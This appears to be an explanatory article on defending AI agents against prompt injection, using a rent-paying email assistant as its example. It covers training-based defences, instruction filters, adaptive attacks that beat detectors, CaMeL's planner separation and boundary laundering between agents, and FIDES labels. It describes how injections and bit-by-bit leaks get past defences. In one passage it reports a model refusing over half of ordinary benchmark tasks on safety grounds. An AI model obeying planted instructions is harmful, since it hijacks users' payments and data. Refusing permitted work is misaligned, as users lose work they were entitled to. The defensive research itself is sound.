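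OpenAI's approach changes only the model's weights and keeps the input's ordinary role labels, which the model learns to rely on more. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024) compares existing models to an operating system that runs every program with full privileges, and proposes training the model to follow the more privileged instruction when two conflict. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) describes the original version as three levels, which OpenAI taught to GPT-3.5 with artificial conflicts. The newer work trains five levels and penalises a violation more heavily if it overrides a higher level. This kind of training also makes labelling mistakes more harmful. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) points out that if a harness puts outside text under a privileged label, the model will give that text more influence.

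*StruQ* (2024) changes both the input and the model's weights. A software front end puts the developer's prompt and the data into separate parts of a fixed format called a structured query. The researchers then use these queries to tune a model that hasn't yet learned to follow instructions, teaching it to follow only those in the prompt part. They reported that the resulting models were secure against a wide class of human-written attacks, including adaptive ones, and had improved resistance to attacks produced by automated optimisation.

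In both designs, the model still has to read the label and may fail to follow it. A third group of designs gives the model each token's origin as a separate signal. ASIDE, for example, uses different embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside the model) for instructions and data. *Origin Is All You Need* (Zhang, Huang and Gu, 2026) goes further and changes how the model combines tokens.

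Their provenance-aware transformer receives a number from 0 to 3 with every token. The harness assigns 0 to the developer's instructions, 1 to the model's own earlier text, 2 to the user's text and any data the developer permits, and 3 to untrusted text from outside. An attacker who writes an email can't choose the number its tokens receive. The model uses the number twice.

First, it adds a learned vector for the origin to the token's embedding:

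x_i = token embedding + α × origin embedding

The factor α starts at 0.1, and training adjusts it so that the origin signal doesn't fade as the embeddings grow.

The second use is in attention, the step in which a model decides how much each earlier token should influence the one it is processing. A standard transformer calculates a score for every pair of tokens from their content alone. Zhang and colleagues add a term that depends only on where the two tokens came from:

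score(i, j) = (q_i · k_j) / √d + B(origin of i, origin of j)

Here q_i and k_j are vectors that the model computes from the two tokens, and d is their length. B starts at zero for most pairs, but at a large negative number, −δ, when a token from the user or the model attends to an untrusted one. Because the model turns scores into weights with an exponential function, this multiplies the untrusted token's weight by e^−δ before the weights are scaled to add up to one. For example, if δ is 5 and an untrusted token would otherwise share the attention equally with one other token, its share falls from 50% to about 0.7%.

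On three test sets unlike the training data, attacks on an undefended Llama-3-8B model succeeded in 17% to 24% of cases. With the new architecture, at most 0.03% succeeded. Much of the improvement came from the training examples, since attacks on a model with the same alignment training but no origin signal succeeded in 0.3% to 8.6% of cases. The architecture made a larger difference for Mistral-7B, where it lowered the rate on one test set from 17.8% to 0.03%. Zhang and colleagues also tried two automated attacks with full access to the Llama model's weights, and both succeeded in less than 2% of attempts.

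These results are less useful for an email assistant than they look. In their training examples, Zhang and colleagues planted an instruction in a document labelled as permitted data and labelled only that instruction as untrusted. A real harness can identify an email as coming from outside but can't identify which sentence in it is the attack, so it would have to label the whole email untrusted. The researchers acknowledge that their model suppresses legitimate text with that label just as it suppresses an attack. The rent assistant would then ignore the amount due in the landlord's email along with any attack. Their measure of utility doesn't capture this loss, because it consists of general questions with no outside document to read.

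### Deleting instructions from tool results

*CommandSans* (Das, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 2025) leaves the agent's model unchanged and edits the text it receives. A small, separate classifier goes through each tool result token by token and removes any instruction addressed to an AI system, whether or not it looks malicious. Because the classifier doesn't follow instructions, it is harder to attack than a second chatbot acting as a guard. Instructions to human readers stay in, so the assistant would still see the landlord's "please pay by Friday".

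The filter can be trained without examples of attacks. The basic version was trained on 4,000 samples of ordinary instruction and tool-use data. An extended version, also trained on 5,431 artificial tool results with planted injections, lowered the success rate of one standard AgentDojo attack from 34.7% to 3.5% with GPT-4o, from 5.0% to 0.7% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and from 16.0% to 0.8% with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Utility without an attack rose by eight percentage points for GPT-4o and fell by four to five for the other two. A detector that blocked suspicious tool results stopped every attack, but agents using it finished fewer than one task in ten.

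The team also asked experts to break the basic version on a simple email agent. The attackers had the source code but not the filter's weights, and could see which words it removed. They succeeded in 2.8% of attempts, compared with 34.4% without the filter. In most of the successful attempts, they disguised keywords with punctuation, and the team has since trained the filter against this. One of 360 submissions got through with text that contained no explicit instruction to an AI.

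The one case in 360 matters because EchoLeak used the same opening, and CommandSans deliberately leaves text addressed to people in place. *PARSE* (2026) notes that, as far as its authors know, nobody has tested this sort of filter on attacks that lack instruction-like wording. They also suspect it might delete legitimate phrases from legal and financial documents, though they haven't shown this. The filter also did poorly on questions about code. It removed the planted instructions but left the malicious code beside them, and the attack success rate fell only from 35.5% to 33.0%.

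### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

Most of the figures so far come from the people who built the defence. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked twelve published defences with methods adapted to each. Some of the defences target jailbreaks, in which the user is the attacker, and the others target prompt injection. The team used four kinds of attack: gradient-based optimisation, reinforcement learning, automated search with a language model, and a contest with more than 500 human participants.

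| Kind of defence | Attack success rate under adaptive attack |
| --- | --- |
| Wording of the prompt | Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching above 95%; RPO 96% to 98% |
| Training on known attacks | StruQ in every case tested; Meta SecAlign 96%; Circuit Breakers 100% |
| Separate detector | Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor above 90%; PIGuard 71% |
| Check that relies on a secret | Data Sentinel in every case tested; MELON 76%, or 95% when the attacker knew the defence |

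AgentDojo's standard attacks had succeeded as little as 1% of the time against spotlighting and 2% of the time against Meta SecAlign. From those numbers alone, both defenses would seem to have nearly solved the problem.

Nasr and colleagues describe spotlighting as the use of delimiter tokens, which is the variant that Hines and colleagues advise against. We therefore can't infer from the 95% figure in Nasr and colleagues how well randomised datamarking or encoding would do. These variants may not do much better, though, because the attacks that worked on models with prompt-based defences were of the same types as those that worked without them. That suggests the attackers were mostly ignoring delimiters rather than forging them, in which case a better marker would help little.

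The attackers in the tests had advantages that a stranger writing to the rent assistant wouldn't have. They had plenty of computing power, and when attacking a detector they could see its confidence score after each try. But an attacker can subscribe to the same assistant and practise on it, and human attackers needed less help than the automated search did. On a selected set of scenarios, the automated search succeeded in 69%, while the human participants between them succeeded in all of them.

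Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors useful against unsophisticated attacks, and the same probably applies to simple markers such as delimiters. Most of the injections that Google and Khodayari's team found on the web were crude. But delimiters alone are not enough protection to let an agent pay strangers.

CommandSans and the provenance-aware transformer were not among the twelve. Only their own developers have run or organised adaptive tests of either.

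### What developers report

Developers now train their main models to resist injection and publish the results in system cards, the safety reports that accompany a release. Many of these results come from tests by the security company Gray Swan, which also ran a large public contest in indirect prompt injection. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe the contest in a paper with contributors from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and government AI institutes in Britain and the United States.

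Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes the system card for Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic released in July 2026. On Gray Swan's indirect-injection benchmark, attackers succeeded 0.2% of the time with one attempt and 2.0% of the time when allowed 15. The rates for the previous model, Opus 4.8, were 0.5% and 5.5%. Among other companies' models in Anthropic's comparison, Meta's Muse Spark had the lowest rate within 15 attempts, at 16.5%, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had a rate of 20.0%.

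OpenAI's own figure for GPT-5.6 Sol is much lower. Help Net Security's *GPT-Red beat human red teamers on a prompt injection test* (2026) reports that the model fails on only 0.05% of direct injections from GPT-Red, OpenAI's automated attacker. At that rate, at least one of fifteen independent attempts would succeed about 0.7% of the time, far below 20%. Both numbers can be right, because OpenAI's test used direct injections, which come through the user's own input, and the company has trained its models on GPT-Red's attacks since GPT-5.3. When GPT-Red attacked GPT-5.1, which predates that training, in a replica of the contest that Dziemian and colleagues describe, it succeeded in 84% of the scenarios.

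Results also depend on the agent's environment and safeguards. VentureBeat reported in February 2026 that an earlier Anthropic model, Opus 4.6, resisted all 200 attack attempts in a coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the success rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that the success rate of prompt injection attacks on Opus 5 in a browser was 3.7% without extra safeguards and zero across 129 scenarios with them. The safeguards scan incoming text for hidden instructions and block dangerous actions before they run, so the zero is a result for the whole product, not the model alone. The test was also fairly small. If the scenarios were independent, a true success rate as high as 2.3% would still produce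 no successes in 129 about one time in twenty.

Gray Swan has since started publishing its own results instead of leaving that to the developers. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports attackers' success rates within 15 attacks, as of late 2026. Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate at 2.3%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon at 2.5%, with Anthropic's models close behind. Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron 3.5 Super VL was at 94.3%, and Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* puts Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro at 64.7%. Gray Swan says it pays for these evaluations itself. It developed new benchmarks for the tracker with Nvidia, apparently without favoring Nvidia's model. The attacks may differ from those in the Opus 5 card, so the 2.3% and the 2.0% don't show which model is safer.

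A developer who hosts an open-weight model and adds only delimiters is therefore in a much worse position than these leading figures suggest.

### From one attempt to thousands of pages

Suppose an agent reads *N* pages, a share *f* of which contain an injection, and each injection succeeds with probability *p*. The expected number of successful attacks is *N* × *f* × *p*. The earlier formula for independent attempts, with *n* = *N* × *f*, gives the chance of at least one success.

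The table uses 5,000 pages and the 0.2% per attempt that Anthropic reported for Opus 5. The share for web pages comes from the scan by Khodayari and colleagues, and the share for résumés comes from the May 2026 study cited in Search Engine Journal.

| What the agent reads | Injections in 5,000 pages | Expected successes | Chance of at least one |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random web pages (1 in 124,000 has an injection) | 0.04 | 0.00008 | About 1 in 12,400 |
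| Résumés (1 in 100) | 50 | 0.1 | About 9.5% |
| Only hostile pages | 5,000 | 10 | Above 99.9% |

The same model is safe enough for casual browsing but a poor choice for screening job applicants without supervision. At 0.2% per attempt, the company screening résumés has roughly a one in ten chance that some applicant's hidden text manipulates the model. The real chance may be lower, because the benchmark's attacks are probably better than the average applicant's.

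The last row overstates the danger because real attempts aren't independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that strong attacks on an older model succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. If the attempts had been independent, the rates would have been about 38% with ten and 99% with a hundred. For Opus 5, the formula predicts 3.0% after 15 attempts, but the card reports 2.0%. Even so, a 63% success rate is bad for anyone whose agent can receive a hundred emails from an attacker.

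The expected number of successful attacks doesn't depend on whether the attacks are independent, and it matters most to a company that runs many agents. Suppose a thief sends one forged rent email to each of a million users of the same assistant, and each email has a 0.2% chance of succeeding. On average, 2,000 assistants will be hijacked. If each pays €1,150 to the thief's account, the users lose €2.3 million, even though 99.8% of the attacks fail. A harness that pays only accounts the user has paid before would block all 2,000 payments.

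## CaMeL: a planner that never reads untrusted text

With spotlighting, the model that reads the landlord's email also decides on the payment. CaMeL, a research system from Google DeepMind, splits these jobs between two models. The model that plans the payment never sees the email, so nothing written in the email can add a step to the plan.

### Two models and a controller

In *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, Willison (2023) proposed splitting an assistant into a planner and a quarantined model. The planner takes the user's request and can call tools, but it reads only trusted text. The quarantined model reads everything else and has no tools. Willison assumes that an attacker could take over the quarantined model at any time. A controller, which is ordinary software, runs the tools and stores their results in variables.

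If the user asks for a summary of the latest email, the assistant works like this:

1. The planner asks the controller to fetch the email and store it as `$VAR1`.
2. The controller stores the email without showing it to the planner.
3. The planner asks for a summary of `$VAR1`.
4. The controller puts the email's text into a prompt for the quarantined model and stores the answer as `$VAR2`.
5. The planner tells the controller to show `$VAR2` to the user.

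The planner can't read the summary either, because a hijacked model could copy the attack into it. Willison allows one exception, which is when the quarantined model has to choose from a fixed list of categories. The controller can then check that the answer is on the list before passing it to the planner.

Willison called his own solution "pretty bad". It makes an assistant harder to build and less pleasant to use, and a single mistake that lets untrusted text reach the planner undoes the protection. The text in `$VAR2` can still deceive the person who reads it, for example by persuading them to paste scrambled private data into an attacker's website.

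### Related patterns

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, three of whom also worked on CaMeL, describe six patterns, including the dual-model design. One pattern removes text from the context once the model no longer needs it. The table lists the other five, roughly from strictest to most flexible, with the rent assistant as the example.

| Pattern | How it works | Paying the rent | What a hostile email can still do |
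| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Action-selector | The model picks from preset actions and never sees their results | Repeats last month's payment | Nothing, but the assistant can't learn of a new rent |
| Plan-then-execute | The model fixes its list of actions before it reads outside text | Reads the email, then pays | Change the amount and the account number |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Checks each email for a rent notice | Get itself counted as a rent notice |
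| Dual model | The planner handles outside text only as variables | Pays the amount in one variable to the account in another | Change what the variables contain |
| Code-then-execute | The planner writes a complete program, which can call tools and quarantined models | Runs a short program | Change the values the program handles |

The order is only approximate, since map-reduce restricts outside data more tightly than plan-then-execute does. In an example from Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, an agent must send this month's invoices to the accounting department. A separate model for each file checks whether it contains an invoice. At worst, the agent then sends a malicious file to accounting, which the file's author could also have achieved with a real invoice.

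A fixed plan can be dangerous even if its tools look harmless. An assistant that tidies a user's files might commit to using only a search command and a move command. An injection in one of the files could still make it search for sensitive documents and copy them to a public network drive.

### How CaMeL runs a request

In *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues presented CaMeL and pointed out a flaw in the dual-model pattern. In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025), Willison accepts the criticism and explains their example.

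A user asks the assistant to send Bob the document he requested at the last meeting. Bob's address and the document's name are in the meeting notes. The planner has the quarantined model extract both, then sends the document. But an instruction hidden in the notes can make the quarantined model return an attacker's address instead of Bob's. The planner passes the address on without seeing it, and the attacker receives the document even though the planner took only the steps the user wanted.

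CaMeL therefore also keeps track of where each value came from. For "pay this month's rent", the planner might write this program, adapted from one of Willison's examples:

```python
email = get_latest_email(about="rent")
rent = query_quarantined_llm(
    "Find the amount due and the account number",
    email,
    output_schema=RentDetails,
)
make_payment(amount=rent.amount, account=rent.account)
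```

1. The planner writes the whole program from the user's request and the descriptions of the tools, before anyone has opened an email. It uses a restricted version of Python, because language models already write Python well.
2. A custom interpreter carries out the program one operation at a time. After the first line, it tags `email` with its source and with the people allowed to read it. CaMeL's designers call these tags capabilities.
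3. The quarantined model reads the email and fills in `RentDetails`, which has room only for an amount and an account number.
4. The interpreter gives `rent` the tags of `email`, because one came from the other.
5. Before `make_payment` runs, the interpreter checks the tags and arguments against a policy. For example, the policy could allow payments to accounts the user has paid before and ask the user about any others.

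The list of permitted readers protects confidentiality. If the user had also asked the assistant to send a flatmate a message, a policy could keep the bank balance out of it, because only the user may read the balance.

The table shows how this program and policy would handle four hostile emails.

| What the email contains | What happens |
| --- | --- |
| An instruction to send the bank balance to a stranger | It fails without any policy, because the program has no step that reads the balance or sends a message |
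| An instruction to give the thief's account number as the landlord's | The number reaches `make_payment`, and the policy asks the user |
| A false account number and no instruction at all | The number reaches `make_payment`, and the policy asks the user |
| The right account number and an inflated rent | The assistant pays too much, unless the policy also limits the amount |

CaMeL stops the first email by design, whatever its wording. The other three affect only the data, so the outcome depends on the policy. A forged record in a tool result would also enter as data.

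The policy can only check whether an account number came from an email and whether the user has paid it before. A false number and a real one from a landlord who has changed banks would give the same results, so the user has to verify the number some other way, for instance by calling the landlord on a phone number they already have.

The split can also improve privacy. The planner has to be a capable model, but extracting an amount from an email is easier, so a smaller model on the user's own computer could do it. The company hosting the planner would then see the request to pay the rent but none of the user's email.

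### Results on AgentDojo

Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025), in *Indirect Prompt Injections*, compared defences on AgentDojo with GPT-4o as the model.

| | Undefended agent | CaMeL |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attack success rate | 57.7% | 0% |
| Utility without an attack | 83.0% | 53.6% |
| Utility under attack | 50.0% | 54.5% |

CaMeL's task completion rate is about 29 percentage points lower than an undefended agent's when there is no attack, but slightly higher under attack. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because Bhagwatkar and colleagues couldn't fully reproduce CaMeL's results and used the published ones instead.

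Debenedetti and colleagues report that on the median task, CaMeL used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as the undefended agent. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) reports that on 17 tasks that involved operating a desktop computer, CaMeL used 1.6 times as many input tokens and 35 times as many output tokens. The planner had to write long programs that allowed for everything the screen might show. CaMeL also had up to five attempts at each task, which may account for some of the extra tokens.

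Other researchers who ran CaMeL found similar security but often lower utility. In *SecureClaw* (2026), which used an adapted version of the released code, none of 629 attacks succeeded, but the agent completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks. On new test cases in *The Devil is in the Context* (2026), CaMeL lowered the attack success rate from 17.5% to 2.5%, with a utility of 27.5%. These percentages are all multiples of 2.5, which suggests about 40 cases, so the 2.5% may be a single successful attack.

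Some of this security comes from the agent stopping early. *MetaPermit* (2026) ran CaMeL with the model MiniMax-M2.7 and examined 5,581 cases in which the attack failed but the agent also left the user's task unfinished. In 4,706 of them, the agent had made at most two tool calls. These figures depend on how well MiniMax-M2.7 writes programs in the form CaMeL needs, and other models may do better.

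A simpler defence appears to do better on the same benchmark. Bhagwatkar and colleagues had a model remove suspicious content from each tool result. This also brought the attack success rate to zero and left utility at 74.1%. But they consider the attacks in existing benchmarks too weak, and CaMeL's advantage should appear mainly against attackers who adapt to the defence.

In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) tested ten defences against an attacker that rewrote its injections after seeing which ones worked. PIGuard, a detector, had blocked every standard attack on GPT-4o-mini, but 28.0% of the rewritten ones succeeded. CaMeL was the most effective defence overall, but it also reduced utility the most on four of the five models.

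The researchers attribute CaMeL's resistance to its tracking of information flow, which makes the wording of an injection irrelevant as long as the policies are correct. However, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) found in *The LLMbda Calculus* that switching on CaMeL's policy checks halved its utility on AgentDojo's banking tasks. With the checks off, the rent assistant completes more tasks but has no protection against the false account number.

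### When the next step depends on a document

CaMeL's planner has to decide on all possible steps before it sees any data. It can plan a rent payment whose amount is in an email, but it can't plan the steps for "do what the landlord asks in the email", because those steps depend on the email's contents.

Ma and colleagues sort tasks by how much the user leaves to outside text. In a fully specified task, the request contains everything. In a parameter-open task, such as paying the bill in a named file, the file supplies details like the amount and the recipient. In an action-open task, such as doing everything on a to-do list at some web address, the list supplies the actions themselves. CaMeL handles action-open tasks worst, and they are also the most dangerous to give an ordinary agent. The standard attack on an undefended GPT-4o-mini agent succeeded in 87.5% of action-open cases, compared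 with 63.9% and 43.3% in the other two categories.

How much this limitation matters depends on how often people need such tasks. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think the choice and order of an email assistant's actions should very rarely depend on untrusted text. They expect a fixed plan to sacrifice little usefulness in most uses, provided the model can write a sufficiently flexible one. Their argument is plausible for rent and holiday notices but weaker for research or programming, where each result helps determine what to do next. Hempel, Loose and colleagues (2026) report in *Kairos* that agents using defences that fix the plan in advance completed almost no work on open-ended tasks.

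A planner can handle more situations by writing more branches. For example, if the email mentions a new account, the program asks the user; otherwise, it pays. But the email then determines which branch the program takes. An attacker still can't add a step, but can choose among the planned ones, so every branch has to be safe even if an attacker picks it.

The planner also has to know the format of each tool's output, because it writes the code that processes the output before seeing any. AgentDojo's standard tool descriptions don't include this information, so CaMeL's designers added it for their tests. Developers only have to do this once for each set of tools, but if they skip it, the agent will be less useful.

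### Policies and tired users

CaMeL's designers acknowledge that users have to write and maintain security policies and may tire of confirming actions. Willison, who has worked in application security for two decades, says he struggles to think through such policies himself. He hopes for a version with well-chosen defaults and a clear interface.

The rent assistant needs only a simple policy. Most people rarely pay a new account, so the assistant would seldom have to ask for approval. An assistant that writes to new customers every day would ask constantly, and Willison expects its users to click "OK" as fast as they can. Even experts make mistakes when tired, and he mentions the security researcher Troy Hunt, who fell for a phishing email while jet-lagged.

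Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest that tracking data through a program could make confirmations more effective. CaMeL's tags would let the assistant say that an account number comes from an outside email and belongs to an account the user has never paid, which is more useful than just asking whether to proceed.

Hempel and colleagues' system, Kairos, reduces the number of questions by having another model decide uncertain cases. It runs an unmodified agent inside a virtual machine and holds back any file change or network request that the policy doesn't clearly allow. Meanwhile, the agent keeps working with a temporary copy, which gives the deciding model more evidence about the action's purpose. When Kairos refused everything the policy didn't cover, the agent completed 42.7% of AgentDojo's ordinary tasks. With the deciding model, it completed 85.1%, and the attack success rate didn't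 measurably change. However, the deciding model reads untrusted text, so an attacker can try to influence its decisions, and 2.7% of attacks still succeeded.

Good policies also depend on an interpreter that tracks values correctly, and Garby and colleagues found two gaps in CaMeL's. First, the interpreter can miss a secret's effect on a value when the secret only causes the program to skip a step. Suppose the program sets the variable `rich` to true and changes it to false only if the balance is low. If the balance is high, the program skips the change. When the condition is arranged in a certain way, `rich` then reveals that the balance is high but has no privacy tag, so the program can send it to anyone.

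Second, when a program fails, ordinary code outside the interpreter runs it again. Each attempt can reveal one bit of a secret through whether the policy blocks it, and repeated attempts can reveal the whole secret. An outsider can't write the planner's program, so the sender of an email can't easily exploit either gap. Still, both gaps make CaMeL's guarantee weaker than its design suggests.

Garby and colleagues built an alternative to CaMeL and proved its security properties by computer. With its checks always on, it completed about as many banking tasks as CaMeL did with its checks off, and only two of 1,296 attacks succeeded. This suggests that some of the utility loss from CaMeL's policy enforcement is avoidable, at least on those tasks.

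### Several agents

Many newer systems use an orchestrator, an agent that divides a task among specialised agents. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) show that running CaMeL in each agent does not secure the whole system. One of the researchers, Shumailov, also helped design CaMeL.

In their demonstration, a user asks for a summary of job applicants to be sent to a colleague on Slack. One agent reads the applicant database, which contains a planted instruction to email the data to an outside address. The database agent and the orchestrator treat the text as untrusted and keep to their plans. But the orchestrator includes the summary in its request to the messaging agent. That agent's planner treats the orchestrator as its user, so it reads the whole request, including the planted instruction, and adds a step that emails the data to the attacker.

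Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering, because text becomes trusted by moving from one agent to another. They also prove that if users can ask any agent to pass a tool's output to another agent, then every system with two or more agents and an untrusted tool has at least one request for which outside text can change the plan.

Their solution, multi-CaMeL, splits each request that one agent sends another into a message and variables. The receiving planner reads the message, which contains instructions, but can't see the variables, which contain data from tools. The interpreter rejects any message that depends on a tool's output, and the variables keep their tags when they move between agents. In the rent example, the orchestrator's message would tell the payment agent to pay the rent using the details provided, and the variables would contain the amount and account number.

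The researchers tested this on MultiAgentDojo, a version of AgentDojo that spreads each set of tools over several agents. Each of five models faced 949 attacks per setup. On average, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent, and 0% with multi-CaMeL. All the attacks that succeeded against CaMeL in each agent used boundary laundering.

Utility varied much more between models. The figures for Claude Fable 5 leave out the 52 of 97 ordinary tasks that it refused on safety grounds, possibly because it recognised a security benchmark.

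| Model | Attack success without CaMeL | Utility without CaMeL | Utility with CaMeL in each agent | Utility with multi-CaMeL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 91.1% | 84.4% | 84.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 86.6% | 73.2% | 66.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 78.4% | 38.1% | 24.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 76.3% | 42.3% | 26.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 27.8% | 13.4% | 7.2% |

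The models that most needed protection, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, lost around 50 percentage points with multi-CaMeL. The two strongest models lost much less, but they had little security to gain on this test. GPT-5.5 lost about 21 points with no measurable gain in security, because it already resisted every attack without CaMeL. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against concluding that GPT-5.5 is safe without CaMeL, because the benchmark's attacks are fixed and adaptive attackers have broken every leading model in larger contests. For a company whose agents handle payments, the reason to use CaMeL with a strong model is to defend against adaptive attackers.

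Most of the lost utility came from planning before seeing the data. On a separate benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks, agents sometimes couldn't find the requested data and returned data for a nearby date or machine instead. The orchestrator had already written its program, so it carried on with the wrong data. Similarly, a rent assistant could use the amount from last month's notice if this month's hadn't arrived.

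All these runs used CaMeL without security policies. The zero for multi-CaMeL shows that outside text didn't add steps to a plan in these tests. It is little evidence of how well CaMeL handles false account numbers, which the policies are meant to catch. No attack succeeded against individual CaMeL by changing only the data, even with no policy to stop it, so the benchmark probably contains few effective attacks of that kind.

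### Use in products

It is unclear whether any widely used harness runs CaMeL's full design. CaMeL helped inspire the critic in Chrome's agent, but Chrome's planner reads web pages, so Chrome lacks the separation that gives CaMeL its guarantee.

Hempel and colleagues point out that defences of this kind need a custom or modified harness, so a company that uses a closed-source agent can't add one itself. Developers also have to re-establish the guarantee whenever the agent changes. Such defences check only the tools the agent has declared. If a coding agent writes and runs a script, the script can change files or contact a server without going through the policy check.

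## FIDES: labels that record where each value came from

CaMeL's planner has to write its whole program before any email is opened. FIDES, a Microsoft system described in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025), lets the planner choose one step at a time, as in an ordinary agent loop. FIDES applies information-flow control, a technique from the 1970s. Ordinary software labels every piece of data by source and secrecy, carries the labels through each step, and checks them before each tool call.

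### How labels combine

A FIDES label has an integrity part, which is T (trusted) or U (untrusted), and a confidentiality part, which is L (low, meaning public) or H (high, meaning secret). Designers often use these two-value scales, according to *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026). The user's request normally has the label (T, L), and the bank balance has (T, H).

The labels have an order, written ⊑ and read as "may flow to":

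T ⊑ U and L ⊑ H

Untrusted data may not go where the policy demands trusted data, and secret data may not go onto a public page. Data labelled (T, L), meaning trusted and public, can therefore go anywhere, while data labelled (U, H), meaning untrusted and secret, is the most restricted.

When a step uses several inputs, its result gets the lowest label that is at or above all of theirs. This operation is called a join and written ⊔:

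(T, H) ⊔ (U, L) = (U, H)

The result is as untrusted as its least trusted input and as secret as its most secret one.

The same rule works with finer labels. A confidentiality label can list the people who may read a document. If Ann, Bob and Carol may read one document and Bob, Carol and Dan may read another, only Bob and Carol may read a text that draws on both. An integrity label can list everyone who could have written something, and the label on a combined text includes every name from both lists. If the two lists above were of possible writers, all four people could have influenced the combined text.

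Costa and colleagues give two basic policies. The first permits a consequential action only if the tool call and all its arguments are trusted. The second permits the agent to send data only if every recipient is allowed to read it. This doesn't stop an attacker from hijacking the agent, but it limits what a hijacked agent can disclose. A developer who enforces only the first policy lets users share their own secrets on purpose, because the decision to share comes from trusted text.

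### A refused payment

Suppose the harness keeps one label for the whole context and the policy requires T for a payment. The rent request then goes like this.

| Step | Label of the new text | Label of the context afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The user asks the assistant to pay the rent | (T, L) | (T, L) |
| The bank returns the balance | (T, H) | (T, L) ⊔ (T, H) = (T, H) |
| The landlord's email gives an amount and an account number | (U, L) | (T, H) ⊔ (U, L) = (U, H) |
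| The model proposes the payment | (U, H), from the context | The harness refuses the payment, because U is not T |

The harness would refuse this payment even if the landlord's email were genuine. It can't determine which parts of the context influenced the model, so it gives the model's output the combined label of everything the model read. Each new tool result can raise the context's label, and nothing lowers it. After reading a single email, the assistant can't make any payment for the rest of the session, even one whose amount and account number the user typed in.

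This spread of restrictive labels, sometimes called label creep, makes an agent much less useful. Costa and colleagues added such a tracker to an ordinary GPT-4o agent and enforced their policies. Without any attack, the agent's utility on AgentDojo fell from 98.8% to 37.5% on banking tasks and from 93.3% to 20.0% on Slack tasks.

One possible remedy is to estimate which messages influenced an answer and regenerate it from those messages alone, so that the new answer can have a less restrictive label. Costa and colleagues say their framework could support this, but they chose to keep untrusted text out of the context instead.

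### Storing the email in variables

When a tool returns a result, FIDES handles it in three steps:

1. The harness labels each field. In an email, the sender's address might be T if the mail server has authenticated it, while the subject and body are U.
2. The harness compares each field's label with the context's. It adds a field to the context only if the field wouldn't raise the context's label. It stores any other field in a variable, and the planner sees just the variable's name.
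3. The planner can use that name as an argument in a later tool call. Just before the tool runs, the harness replaces the name with the stored text.

Willison's dual-model pattern hides all outside text from the planner. FIDES hides only what would restrict the planner's later actions, so the planner can still see who sent an email and when, if those fields are trusted.

Variables also let the harness label a tool call separately from its arguments. For example, the decision to pay can be labeled trusted and the account number untrusted. The developer chooses which labels to check. That choice matters a great deal in the rent example, where the policy in the table accepts an untrusted amount.

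| Where the account number comes from | Integrity of the call | Integrity of the account number | If the policy checks only the call | If it also checks the account number |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The planner read it in the email | U | U | Refused | Refused |
| A variable with text from the email | T | U | Paid | Refused |
| The bank's list of saved payees | T | T | Paid | Paid |

Sometimes the planner can't choose its next step without knowing what an email says. It can open the variable, which raises the context's label, or it can have a quarantined model answer a question about the text. FIDES can restrict that answer to yes or no, or to one option from a fixed list, by preventing the quarantined model from generating anything else. For the rent, the steps might be:

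1. The planner fetches the email, and the harness stores the body in a variable.
2. The planner has the quarantined model answer whether the email announces a new rent, yes or no.
3. The planner reads the answer.
4. If the answer is no, the planner pays the usual amount. If it is yes, the planner has the quarantined model extract the new amount into another variable and asks the user to confirm it.

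FIDES adds the type of the answer to its label. It orders types by how much information they can carry, from yes or no, to a fixed list, to free text. So a policy can allow a payment after the planner has read an untrusted yes or no, but refuse one after it has read an untrusted paragraph.

### What a yes or no can still carry

Whoever writes the email can influence the answer. A false "no" would make the assistant pay last month's rent, and a false "yes" would make it ask the user an unnecessary question. The attacker can't fit a new instruction into one word but can choose which of the planner's branches runs, as with CaMeL.

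Several answers together can carry more information than one. With *k* yes-or-no answers, an attacker can select any of 2^*k* combinations, or 1,024 with ten answers. If a badly designed assistant had the quarantined model report an account number one digit at a time, the attacker could choose each digit from a short list and supply the whole number through answers that each looked harmless.

Secrets can leak in the same way. An answer to "is the balance above €511?" reveals one bit, and ten well-chosen questions of this kind identify any whole-euro balance from €0 to €1,023. A policy that approves each answer because it reveals so little would not detect this leak unless it also tracked the total revealed.

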